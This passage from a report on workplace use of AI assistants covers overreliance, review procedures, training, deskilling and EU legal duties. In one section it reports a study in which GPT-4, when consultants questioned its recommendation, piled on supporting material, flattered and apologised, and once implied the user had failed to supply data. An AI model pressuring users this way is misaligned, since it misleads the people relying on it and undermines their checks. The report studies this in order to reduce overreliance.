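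Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

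Showing the purchasing manager the penalty clause beside the assistant's claim about it is more useful than linking to the 12-page contract. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

People were also more careful when a wrong answer visibly contradicted itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but it then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those three 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the rest. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers. Still, a deployer could use software to find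 and mark contradictions. The deployer should also avoid telling the assistant to tidy up its replies, because that might remove the contradiction and leave the error.

### Caps on turns and fresh chats

The argument for capping conversations or requiring fresh chats is that models are less accurate when facts arrive over several messages, and some become more agreeable in long chats. None of the experiments described so far tested whether either measure changes how many wrong answers people accept.

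The indirect evidence about people gives little support to a message cap. Longer conversations did not produce more switching in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and He and colleagues attributed the decline in checking they observed to fatigue. A six-message cap doesn't give a tired employee the break she needs if she can open another chat straight away.

A cap could also stop the manager just before the question that would have exposed a mistake. Limits on the length of replies can make conversations longer. When Chen and Gero restricted their chatbot to one sentence at a time, people sent an average of 6.0 messages instead of 2.1, and the added length may have made the model less reliable.

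There is better evidence for starting a new chat. Li and colleagues tested removing the model's earlier replies, which is close to pasting all of one's messages into a new chat. On tasks with a definite right answer, removing the replies raised the share of right answers from 69% to about 75%, though part of the gain may come just from giving the model a second try.

The manager can get most of this benefit by writing one complete message once she knows what she needs. She opens a new chat, attaches both quotations, lists every requirement and asks for the comparison again. She should write the list herself, because a summary by the assistant may repeat an early mistake. She should also turn memory off, because it may bring information from the earlier chat into the new one.

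If the second answer differs from the first, she has a reason to look at the contract, but she still has to do any check the rules require even if the answers match. A deployer shouldn't expect staff to start fresh chats unprompted, because only 10.8% of participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues started a new chat at any point in three tasks.

### Restricting access

A company can restrict access by task or by role. Restrictions by task follow from the grades of use, but software can enforce them only roughly. An administrator can keep the assistant out of the personnel system and use the system prompt to tell it to decline questions about dismissals. But a manager can still ask what a company should do about "an employee who is often late".

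The advice experiments showed that self-rated expertise is a poor basis for restrictions by role. A better criterion is whether the person can carry out the check specified in the rule. A buyer who can open the signed contract can verify the assistant's reading of the penalty clause, while a temporary worker without access to the contract files can't. Giving the temporary worker access to the files may be better than taking away the assistant.

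### What the limits cost

Managers will object first to the lost time. All six obstacles that Chen and Gero tested made people slower than they were with an ordinary chatbot, and on average people also took longer with each one than when they wrote the paragraph without AI. If a company has to slow staff down that much to make an assistant safe for a task, it may do better to have them do the task without it. The paragraphs were very short, though, and a few extra minutes matter less in a decision that takes a day.

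Rejecting correct advice usually costs more than the extra staff time. Suppose an answer-first rule in the invoice example reduces acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, as forcing did in the meal experiment. For 1,000 disputes, this prevents 17.5 accepted errors and saves £70,000 at £4,000 each. If writing down a first answer takes four minutes at £30 an hour, the staff time costs £2,000. Each percentage-point drop in acceptance of correct advice adds nine ordinary mistakes, which cost £9,000 in total. The rule therefore saves money if acceptance of correct advice falls by less than about 7.6 points.

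If an accepted error cost only £1,000, the rule would cost more than it saves after a fall of 1.7 points, which is a good reason not to apply it to decisions where errors cost little. The figure of a quarter comes from a laboratory task about food, so a deployer should measure both rates with a seeded-error test before applying the rule to everyone.

Staff may also resent the limits. In the meal experiment, people who said they would like to use a system often tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues found that people preferred the less effective kind of question. A deployer that picks limits by popularity may therefore pick weak ones. But resentment leads to workarounds. When Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", another padded prompts with strings of repeated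 letters, and a third pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

Of the six obstacles, requiring people to draft their own response first increased frustration the least. Many participants wrote a real position instead of a token reply. This makes it the easiest limit to justify to staff, at least for short writing tasks. Some participants also wanted to turn the obstacles on and off. A company can't make a required check optional, but it can apply each limit only to the decisions that need it and explain why those decisions need it.

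The most serious workaround is using tools that the company hasn't approved. An employee who finds the office assistant slow or evasive can ask a chatbot on a phone, where the employer has no control over memory, tone or company data and no log of the advice. The West Midlands Police and Deloitte cases suggest that prohibitions don't reliably prevent this, but neither shows how often tighter limits push staff to other tools.

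One response is to put the limit in the workflow instead of the chat window. For example, the invoice system can require an employee to enter a first answer and the number of the relevant clause before it accepts a refusal. The rule then applies whichever chatbot she used. She can still fill in the boxes with a chatbot's text, so someone has to compare a sample of entries with the contracts. The approved assistant should also remain the most convenient one for ordinary work. If a company adds extra steps to every question, including the wording of an email, staff have a reason to switch to another assistant on the first day.

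### Matching limits to decisions

The table matches the four kinds of limit to the grades of use. It is based on both the experimental results and judgment, and the entries on access and fresh chats rely more on judgment than the others do.

| Limit | Free use | Use with checks | No use for the decision itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | None | Own answer first, recorded outside the chat, where an accepted error is costly and staff have time | Staff decide before they ask the assistant to draft anything |
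| Content | Recommendation with reasons | Recommendation with reasons, and the source passage beside each claim | Documents and quotations only, with no recommendation |
| Extent | No cap; a fresh chat when the subject changes | No cap; a fresh chat with all the facts in one message before the final answer | A fresh chat for drafting, after the decision |
| Access | All staff | Staff who can carry out the named check | Blocked for advice on the decision; open for finding documents and drafting |

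## Human review, training and keeping skills

Most of the rules so far end with a person comparing the assistant's answer with a contract or another source. How many errors that reviewer catches depends largely on what they check the answer against and whether they gain anything by looking closely. Employers often treat having a reviewer as enough to make an assistant safe.

### How many wrong answers people catch

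*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and argue for the intuitive wrong answer to the rest.

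In the first experiment, people with access consulted the assistant on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure somewhat overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

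Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half the advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Reviewers who consult the assistant therefore shouldn't treat their own confidence in an answer as a check on it.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate whether they used the assistant or not, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

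In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The first two rows of the table cover only puzzles where people consulted the assistant.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
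| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected more wrong advice and accepted more right advice, which few of the controls in earlier sections achieved. But they still followed 57.7% of the wrong advice, and they did worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant.

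In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback alone did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Payment may explain why Shaw and Nave's results differed, but they always combined it with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the two. Their puzzles were also unusually easy to check. Anyone who tries 10 cents for the ball finds that the total comes to $1.20. Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to check, and checking helps most when errors are easy to find.

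The assistant in these experiments was wrong far more often than a workplace assistant would be. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 65% of the puzzles without payment and feedback, and 77% with them. Both figures are well above what people managed alone. The experiments therefore support improving review more than removing the assistant, but they used brain-teasers, which few office decisions resemble.

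An employer that wants to copy Shaw and Nave's incentive should reward correct final decisions. A bonus for each override would pay staff to reject the chatbot's advice even when it is good.

### Why a check has to leave the chat

A reviewer who doubts an answer often starts by asking the assistant to justify it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4 while working on a clothing-brand case like the one it got wrong in the 2023 experiment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

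When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics and other material to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and stressed how much effort it was making, but its conclusion stayed the same. After still more questions, its replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply suggested that the user had failed to supply any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

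*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure, 72, probably counts only those who tried to check the output. If so, the 4,339 prompts more likely came from the full 244, because 72 people would have had to send about 60 each in a task that took roughly half an hour.

The study has weaknesses. Downes, a writer on education and technology, points out that the researchers used a 2023 model and doubts that the case had a single correct answer. If it didn't, replies defending GPT-4's recommendation were reasonable. A record of GPT-4's replies also can't show how many consultants gave in because of them.

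The first tactic, adding more material, has some independent support. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports a study of nearly 77,000 British participants in which the quantity of information made chatbots persuasive, even when some of it was false. Psychological tricks and personalisation mattered less. An employee who asks a chatbot for more reasons may therefore become more convinced of a wrong answer.

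Nobody appears to have repeated the consulting study on a current model. The nearest tests, by Guo and colleagues, found that GPT-5.2 rarely gave up a right answer but often ended up accepting a wrong option when every option was wrong. Those tests offered the model other answers instead of asking it to justify its own, so they don't show how it would respond to a sceptical consultant. A current assistant might defend an error or abandon a correct answer to please the user.

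The purchasing manager learns little from whether an assistant defends or withdraws an answer when she challenges it. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and she challenges them all. It defends 81 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and withdraws the rest.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Answers it defends | 81 | 8 | 91% |
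| Answers it withdraws | 9 | 2 | 82% |

If the assistant stands by an answer when challenged, the chance that the answer is right rises by one percentage point. Someone who treats a withdrawn answer as proof of a mistake will usually discard a right answer. These rates are invented, but a deployer can measure the real ones by challenging the assistant on past cases.

The manager should therefore check the assistant's answers outside the chat, whether the assistant tends to argue or to give in. She can still use the chat to find out where to look. Asking "Which clause sets the penalty?" is useful if she then reads that clause in the contract.

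Walsh reports that the researchers also recommend "judge agents", language models that criticise the output of other models. Judge agents can cheaply pick out answers for a person to examine, but they are less suited to replacing that person because different models make many of the same mistakes. A judge agent should therefore read the signed contract too.

### Asking colleagues instead

Colleagues are another source of doubt. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) compares them with ChatGPT. Nearly 300 executives and managers saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be a month later. Half could then put questions to ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the share with one another.

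The executives who used ChatGPT became significantly more optimistic and confident, and they made worse forecasts than the discussion group. Discussion made people more cautious. The article suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured people, while colleagues expressed scepticism.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of forecasting skill. All 300 forecasts were for the price of the same share over one month, so they were judged against a single outcome. If ChatGPT makes people more optimistic, its users will seem worse at forecasting if the price disappoints that month and better if it rises sharply. A fairer test would use many shares and several periods.

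The rise in confidence matters more, because it doesn't depend on how Nvidia's price moved and it matches what Shaw and Nave found with puzzles. This is a modest reason to have someone who took no part in the chat review a costly decision before the company acts on it. A colleague who consults the same assistant first may pick up the same optimism.

### A procedure for review and signature

The procedure below is for decisions where staff may use the assistant only if they also carry out checks. It is based on the evidence above and the cases in earlier sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

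1. **Check the facts against independent sources.** The author lists the facts that would change the decision if they were wrong, and checks each against something the assistant didn't write. For the purchasing manager, these are the two prices, the penalty clause and B's delivery record. If the assistant supplied a link, she opens the page and reads the passage.
2. **Name one person who signs.** The signer must be able to do the check, have time for it and have the authority to stop the decision. Signing means "I have checked these facts and I would defend this choice". A team's name isn't enough, since each member may assume that another one looked.
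3. **Write down the reason.** The signer gives the reason in a few sentences and cites the page of each source. This applies to accepted advice as well as overrides. If only overrides need a reason, accepting becomes the easier choice, and tired staff will take it.
4. **Add a second reader when an error would be costly.** The second reader gets the question and the source documents first, records an answer, and only then sees the recommendation and the signer's reasons. If the two disagree, they settle it from the documents.
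5. **Tell both of them how it turned out.** When the legal department corrects a reading or a supplier misses its dates, the news goes back to the people who signed.

Seniority is a poor guide to who should sign. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey by Charter, a company that studies the workplace, of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. The survey measured trust, so it doesn't show that executives accept more wrong answers. Still, the director who receives the purchasing manager's memo may be less inclined to question it than the clerk who files the contracts.

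Reviewers need the authority to block a decision as much as they need to be careful. In the Krafton case, a colleague warned the chief executive that his plan could end in a lawsuit, but he went ahead. A reviewer who could only comment would not have changed the outcome.

The value of a second reader depends on what that person reads. In the invoice example, staff accept 855 right answers and 70 wrong ones in 1,000 disputes. If a second reader checked these 925 decisions using only the memos and was as discerning as the first, they would reject 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. This would prevent 21 accepted errors, saving £84,000, but add about 43 ordinary mistakes, costing £43,000. The net gain would be about £45 per decision, before paying the reader.

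If the second reader instead opens the contract and rejects 80% of the wrong answers and the same 5% of the right ones, the net gain rises to about £196 per decision. A second reader who trusts the first signature and approves nearly everything may not be worth the time the review takes. If errors cost only £1,000 each, the reader who works from memos would do more harm than good, because the 43 new errors would outweigh the 21 corrected ones.

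(Some laws also require that a human reviewer have real influence on certain decisions, which the next section covers.)

### Saying that an assistant helped

A second reader can work faster if the memo states what the assistant contributed, but staff have a reason not to disclose it. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman (2026) measured that reason in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly*. In five, participants played games in which they decided whether to trust another person and could gain or lose real money. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed work by their graduate students, according to Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew-language article on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

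In one experiment, people acting as supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% if the employee had used it. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that the participants did not base this decision on the quality of the work.

Some suspicion of AI-assisted work is reasonable if it leads a supervisor to read more carefully. But distrusting a report without reading it is no better than accepting it unread, because neither separates good work from bad. Such distrust also punishes the employee who used the assistant and then checked every clause.

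Permission to use AI at work didn't remove the trust penalty for using it. According to Blizovsky, only when the employer explicitly encouraged AI use did the penalty shrink so much that it was no longer statistically significant. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) likewise reports that using AI harms career evaluations unless company policy explicitly encourages it. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even in workplaces that encourage AI use. Both positions can be right, because an effect too small to be statistically significant is not necessarily zero.

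The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes research by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found that people lose trust when they disclose AI use but lose more when someone else exposes them. Employees can still have a selfish reason to stay silent if they are unlikely to be caught. For example, someone who expects to lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being found out would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that mistrust of the employer also discourages staff from being open about their use of AI.

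The University of Arizona reports that Schilke and Reimann found no consensus on whether disclosing AI use should be voluntary or mandatory, and that they don't know whether the penalty for disclosing it will fade as AI becomes more common. A voluntary rule seems the worse choice for decisions that need checks, because people who disclose are penalized and reviewers still can't tell whether a memo without a disclosure was written with AI. But a mandatory rule for every email would produce notices that people ignore.

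A company could instead put the same field in every memo template for these decisions and have everyone fill it in, including people who used no AI. A useful entry might read: "The assistant compared the two quotations. I read clause 9 and the delivery schedule in both. I did not check the carriage costs." From this the director can see where the memo is weakest, which would not be clear from "Prepared with AI". Nobody has shown that such wording reduces the penalty. The company can also state which uses of AI it encourages and tell supervisors to judge the work by reading it.

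### What training achieves

There is little evidence that training courses help people catch AI errors, though employers often respond to AI mistakes with one. In the 2023 consulting experiment, the short introduction to prompting did not help people choose the right brand and may have made their choices worse. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, reports that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge GPT-4's output. Deloitte's training in checking sources did not prevent its invented references either.

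One explanation is that a course can raise people's confidence faster than it improves their judgment. Someone who has just learned to get a well-organised answer may take the organisation as a sign that they used the tool properly. The prompting result fits this explanation, but the drop was too uncertain to establish it. The puzzles and the Nvidia forecasts provide firmer evidence that merely using an assistant raises confidence. A course of mainly successful demonstrations could well raise it further.

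A deployer can find out whether its course has this effect. Before and after the course, staff settle some closed disputes with the assistant and say how sure they are of each decision. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Average confidence | Decisions right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| After the course | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The course made people slightly more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. They may now skip checks they used to do. A feedback form would have missed the overconfidence, since people who feel more competent tend to rate the course highly. A comparison group that takes the same tests without the course would show how much of the change comes from practice alone.

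Practice on real mistakes is more promising than a lecture about them. The best support comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which participants who were told immediately whether they were right rejected wrong advice twice as often as the others. But the feedback and payment continued throughout the experiment, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last without them. The effect of an afternoon of exercises may fade once staff return to work without feedback.

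A course could use closed cases from the team's own files. Each person decides a case with the assistant's advice, opens the source, and then sees the right answer and the sentence in the contract that settles it. The cases should include right advice that looks odd as well as wrong advice that looks fine, so that people don't learn to reject the advice by default. The trainer should explain that the assistant's advice is wrong far more often in the exercises than in ordinary work. Each person should see their results separately for each type of case.

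Walsh reports that the researchers who ran the consulting study would also train staff to recognise an assistant's persuasive tactics. This may help, but the study observed the tactics without testing the training. A simpler and safer lesson is to open the source whatever the tone of the reply.

The seeded-error test can then measure whether the course worked, which a certificate of attendance cannot show. The course worked if, a few months later, staff accept less of the wrong advice and at least as much of the correct advice as before.

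### Whether skills fade

Review depends on people who could do the task, or at least recognise bad work. If using an assistant weakens those skills, the checks become less effective over time even though the procedure stays the same.

The best causal evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which gave the right answer to anyone who asked. After 5 to 12 questions, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone got three more questions to work on alone. People could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

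The table covers those three final questions.

| | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI solved significantly fewer questions on their own. They also skipped more questions, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

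The first experiment overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, they dropped 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

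How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the comparison group. Leaving the AI unused would not have improved their fractions, so the more able or determined participants probably chose to work alone. The same may be partly true of those who asked for hints.

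These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the final questions followed immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years. The comparison group had also just spent ten minutes practising on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. The results therefore don't show that an experienced buyer who has read 500 contracts would lose that skill by using AI.

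Most of the longer studies were done outside offices. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm. They also cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which using AI was associated with weaker performance without it. Observational studies can't rule out other causes, such as changes in workload.

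The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) announces theoretical research by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues. They argue that managers build practical wisdom from experience and from dealing with people, and that handing their thinking to AI can gradually erode it. They expect this "epistemic de-skilling" mainly when managers are short of time. They expect the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", when managers know they will have to justify a decision and use the gaps in the AI's explanations as a prompt to think. The theory gives a further reason to require a written justification, but the researchers did not measure any manager's skill before and after using AI.

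Workers themselves report some decline. In a May 2026 survey by GoTo, which sells information technology, half of employees said they depended too much on AI at work, according to HR Dive. Among the youngest workers, 46% said relying on it had made them less intelligent. These answers show that people are worried, but nobody tested whether they were right.

### Practice without the assistant

A company needs to preserve only the skills that its required checks depend on. If a rule requires the buyer to read the penalty clause, the company needs buyers who can understand such clauses. Little is lost if staff forget how to format a reference list, provided they can still look up the references.

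The easiest way to practise is to try a task before asking the chatbot. *The give-up reflex*, a short training guide, suggests working on a hard task for five to ten minutes before opening the assistant, and skipping this step for routine work. The experiments by Liu and colleagues didn't test that advice or any particular number of minutes. But if a company already has an answer-first rule, its staff get some of this practice without extra effort.

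Staff can also ask for help that leaves the judgment to them. The purchasing manager could ask the assistant where the contract deals with late delivery, then work out for herself what the clause allows. This saves her the search, and she still practises interpreting contracts, which is the skill she needs to keep.

A team can also settle some cases entirely without the assistant. In the invoice example, staff working alone make ordinary mistakes that cost an average of £200 per dispute. With the assistant and a £50 check against the contract, the average is £175. Settling 50 of the 1,000 disputes unaided would therefore add only about £1,250 a year in errors, plus the extra staff time. The software should pick the cases at random, or people will choose the easy ones. Someone should promptly tell the team which decisions were wrong, because practice without correction can make a mistake habitual.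 Decisions with very high costs should be excluded, and staff can practise on closed cases of that kind instead.

Cases that staff decide without the chatbot also give a rough measure of how skilled the team still is. If staff get 80% of 50 such cases right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would go unnoticed for a long time, but a fall to 60% would be clear enough to act on.

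New employees need more practice than this because they have no earlier skill to maintain. A trainee who has only seen the assistant's readings of penalty clauses can't be expected to notice when one is wrong. The company could have trainees decide closed cases alone until they do about as well as established staff, and then let them use the assistant for live disputes. This would delay the benefit of the assistant by some weeks for each newcomer.

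The amount of practice needed to keep a skill is unknown and probably differs between reading contracts and negotiating with suppliers. A team could start by handling one case in 20 without the chatbot and raise the share if its unaided accuracy drops.

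## Legal duties and supervisors' expectations

An employer can choose who signs a decision, but it can't pass the responsibility to a chatbot, which is not a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

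When staff act on a chatbot's advice, a supplier or job applicant with a legal claim will usually bring it against the employer. Krafton, for example, was held responsible for a breach of contract even though ChatGPT had suggested much of the plan. The employee may face discipline, and a court or professional body can sanction a lawyer personally. Recovering the loss from the chatbot's developer is harder because standard contracts commonly limit the developer's liability for wrong answers.

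The rules on reliance itself mostly protect people rather than companies, so they largely don't cover the purchasing manager's choice between two suppliers. A better test of these rules would be a hiring manager who gives the assistant 40 job applications, asks for a ranking and interviews the top five. She has done this for a year and has always followed the ranking.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

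The AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. It calls a developer a "provider". The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if they use an AI system's output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A New York head office that uses AI to rank applicants for its Paris branch could therefore come under the Act.

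The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed some duties and weakened Article 4, the AI literacy duty that has applied since 2 February 2025. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

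The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers ordinary chatbots and employers of every size. Employers don't need certificates or an AI officer, but the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. It recommends keeping records of each course's content, length and attendees.

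The hiring manager's employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a suitable course, even if she went on accepting every ranking. There is little evidence that courses help people catch errors, so meeting this duty shows little about reliance. Article 4 doesn't require a seeded-error test before and after the course, but the results would be useful evidence if a rejected applicant later accused the company of carelessness.

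Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding but apply only to high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed them for hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems.

*Article 14* is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's answers automatically or too readily. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its human overseers stay alert to this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

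An unofficial guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, suggests that an inspector would look for a confidence indicator and some friction before important actions. Neither is certain to reduce overreliance. In the experiments described earlier, one detailed display of uncertainty led people to check less, and another led them to agree with the AI more often.

Article 26 sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk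 system at work. The employer must also tell job applicants that such a system helps decide their case. Breaching these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The hiring manager's agreement with the ranking every time would not in itself breach Article 26, because she may have read every application and found the ranking sensible. But if she had 20 minutes for 40 applications, or if her director expected her to follow the ranking, the employer would struggle to show that she had the support or authority to disagree.

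### When a general assistant becomes high-risk

The Act lists hiring and consumer credit as high-risk uses. A general assistant can be used for either without being sold for it, so its classification depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use described in the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the assistant to rank candidates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and notes that many developers explicitly advertise theirs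 for recruitment and other human resources work.

If the developer has clearly and consistently excluded hiring as a use, the employer may take on the developer's role. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general assistant so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. A company that writes a system prompt for ranking applicants and gives the resulting tool to all its recruiters has probably changed the purpose in this way. It is less clear whether one manager does so by pasting applications into an ordinary chat. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

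Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. In an example from the European Commission, a tool lists the top five candidates for recruiters, who are free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its ranking is a main input to their decision. Exceptions exist for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but a tool that recommends a particular outcome doesn't qualify. Nor does any listed system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

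| What the assistant does | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or scores how well they fit the job | High-risk |
| Converts applications to one format, without judging them | Exempt |
| Assesses whether a consumer can repay a loan | High-risk |
| Assesses whether a company can repay a loan | Not high-risk |
| Compares bids from two supplier companies | Not high-risk |
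| Recommends which employee to dismiss | High-risk |

The use in the bids row may become high-risk if one bidder is self-employed and the assistant in practice judges the person instead of the bid. Employers should also be careful when measuring reliance, because the high-risk list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Counting overrides in a spreadsheet doesn't involve AI, but asking an assistant to pick out careless employees from the logs might be a high-risk use.

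These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to publish the final guidelines by the end of 2026. An employer can already ask its supplier in writing whether the assistant's intended purpose includes hiring, and block that use if the answer is vague.

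### Decisions that a person only appears to make

In the EU, the UK and California, the main data protection rules on automated decisions apply when no person is really involved. A decision that a person genuinely reviews can therefore fall outside those rules, although the review can't remove the tool from the AI Act's high-risk list.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand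 human intervention and contest the result.

An employer can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who clicks a button to reject 35 applicants without opening their applications probably fails that test.

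The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of decision-making. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan and gave the scores to lenders. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked what data her score was based on, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general explanation. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

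The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company might have had to explain a refusal, because the credit agency would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

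In hiring, the judgment matters most when another company ranks the applicants. If a recruitment agency ranks them with an assistant and the employer always follows the ranking, the agency may have made the automated decision. If the employer runs the assistant itself, it is already responsible, and the dispute will be about whether the manager really reviewed the ranking. The judgment concerned credit scores, so applying it to hiring is an inference, though a fairly natural one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so employers should check the current text.

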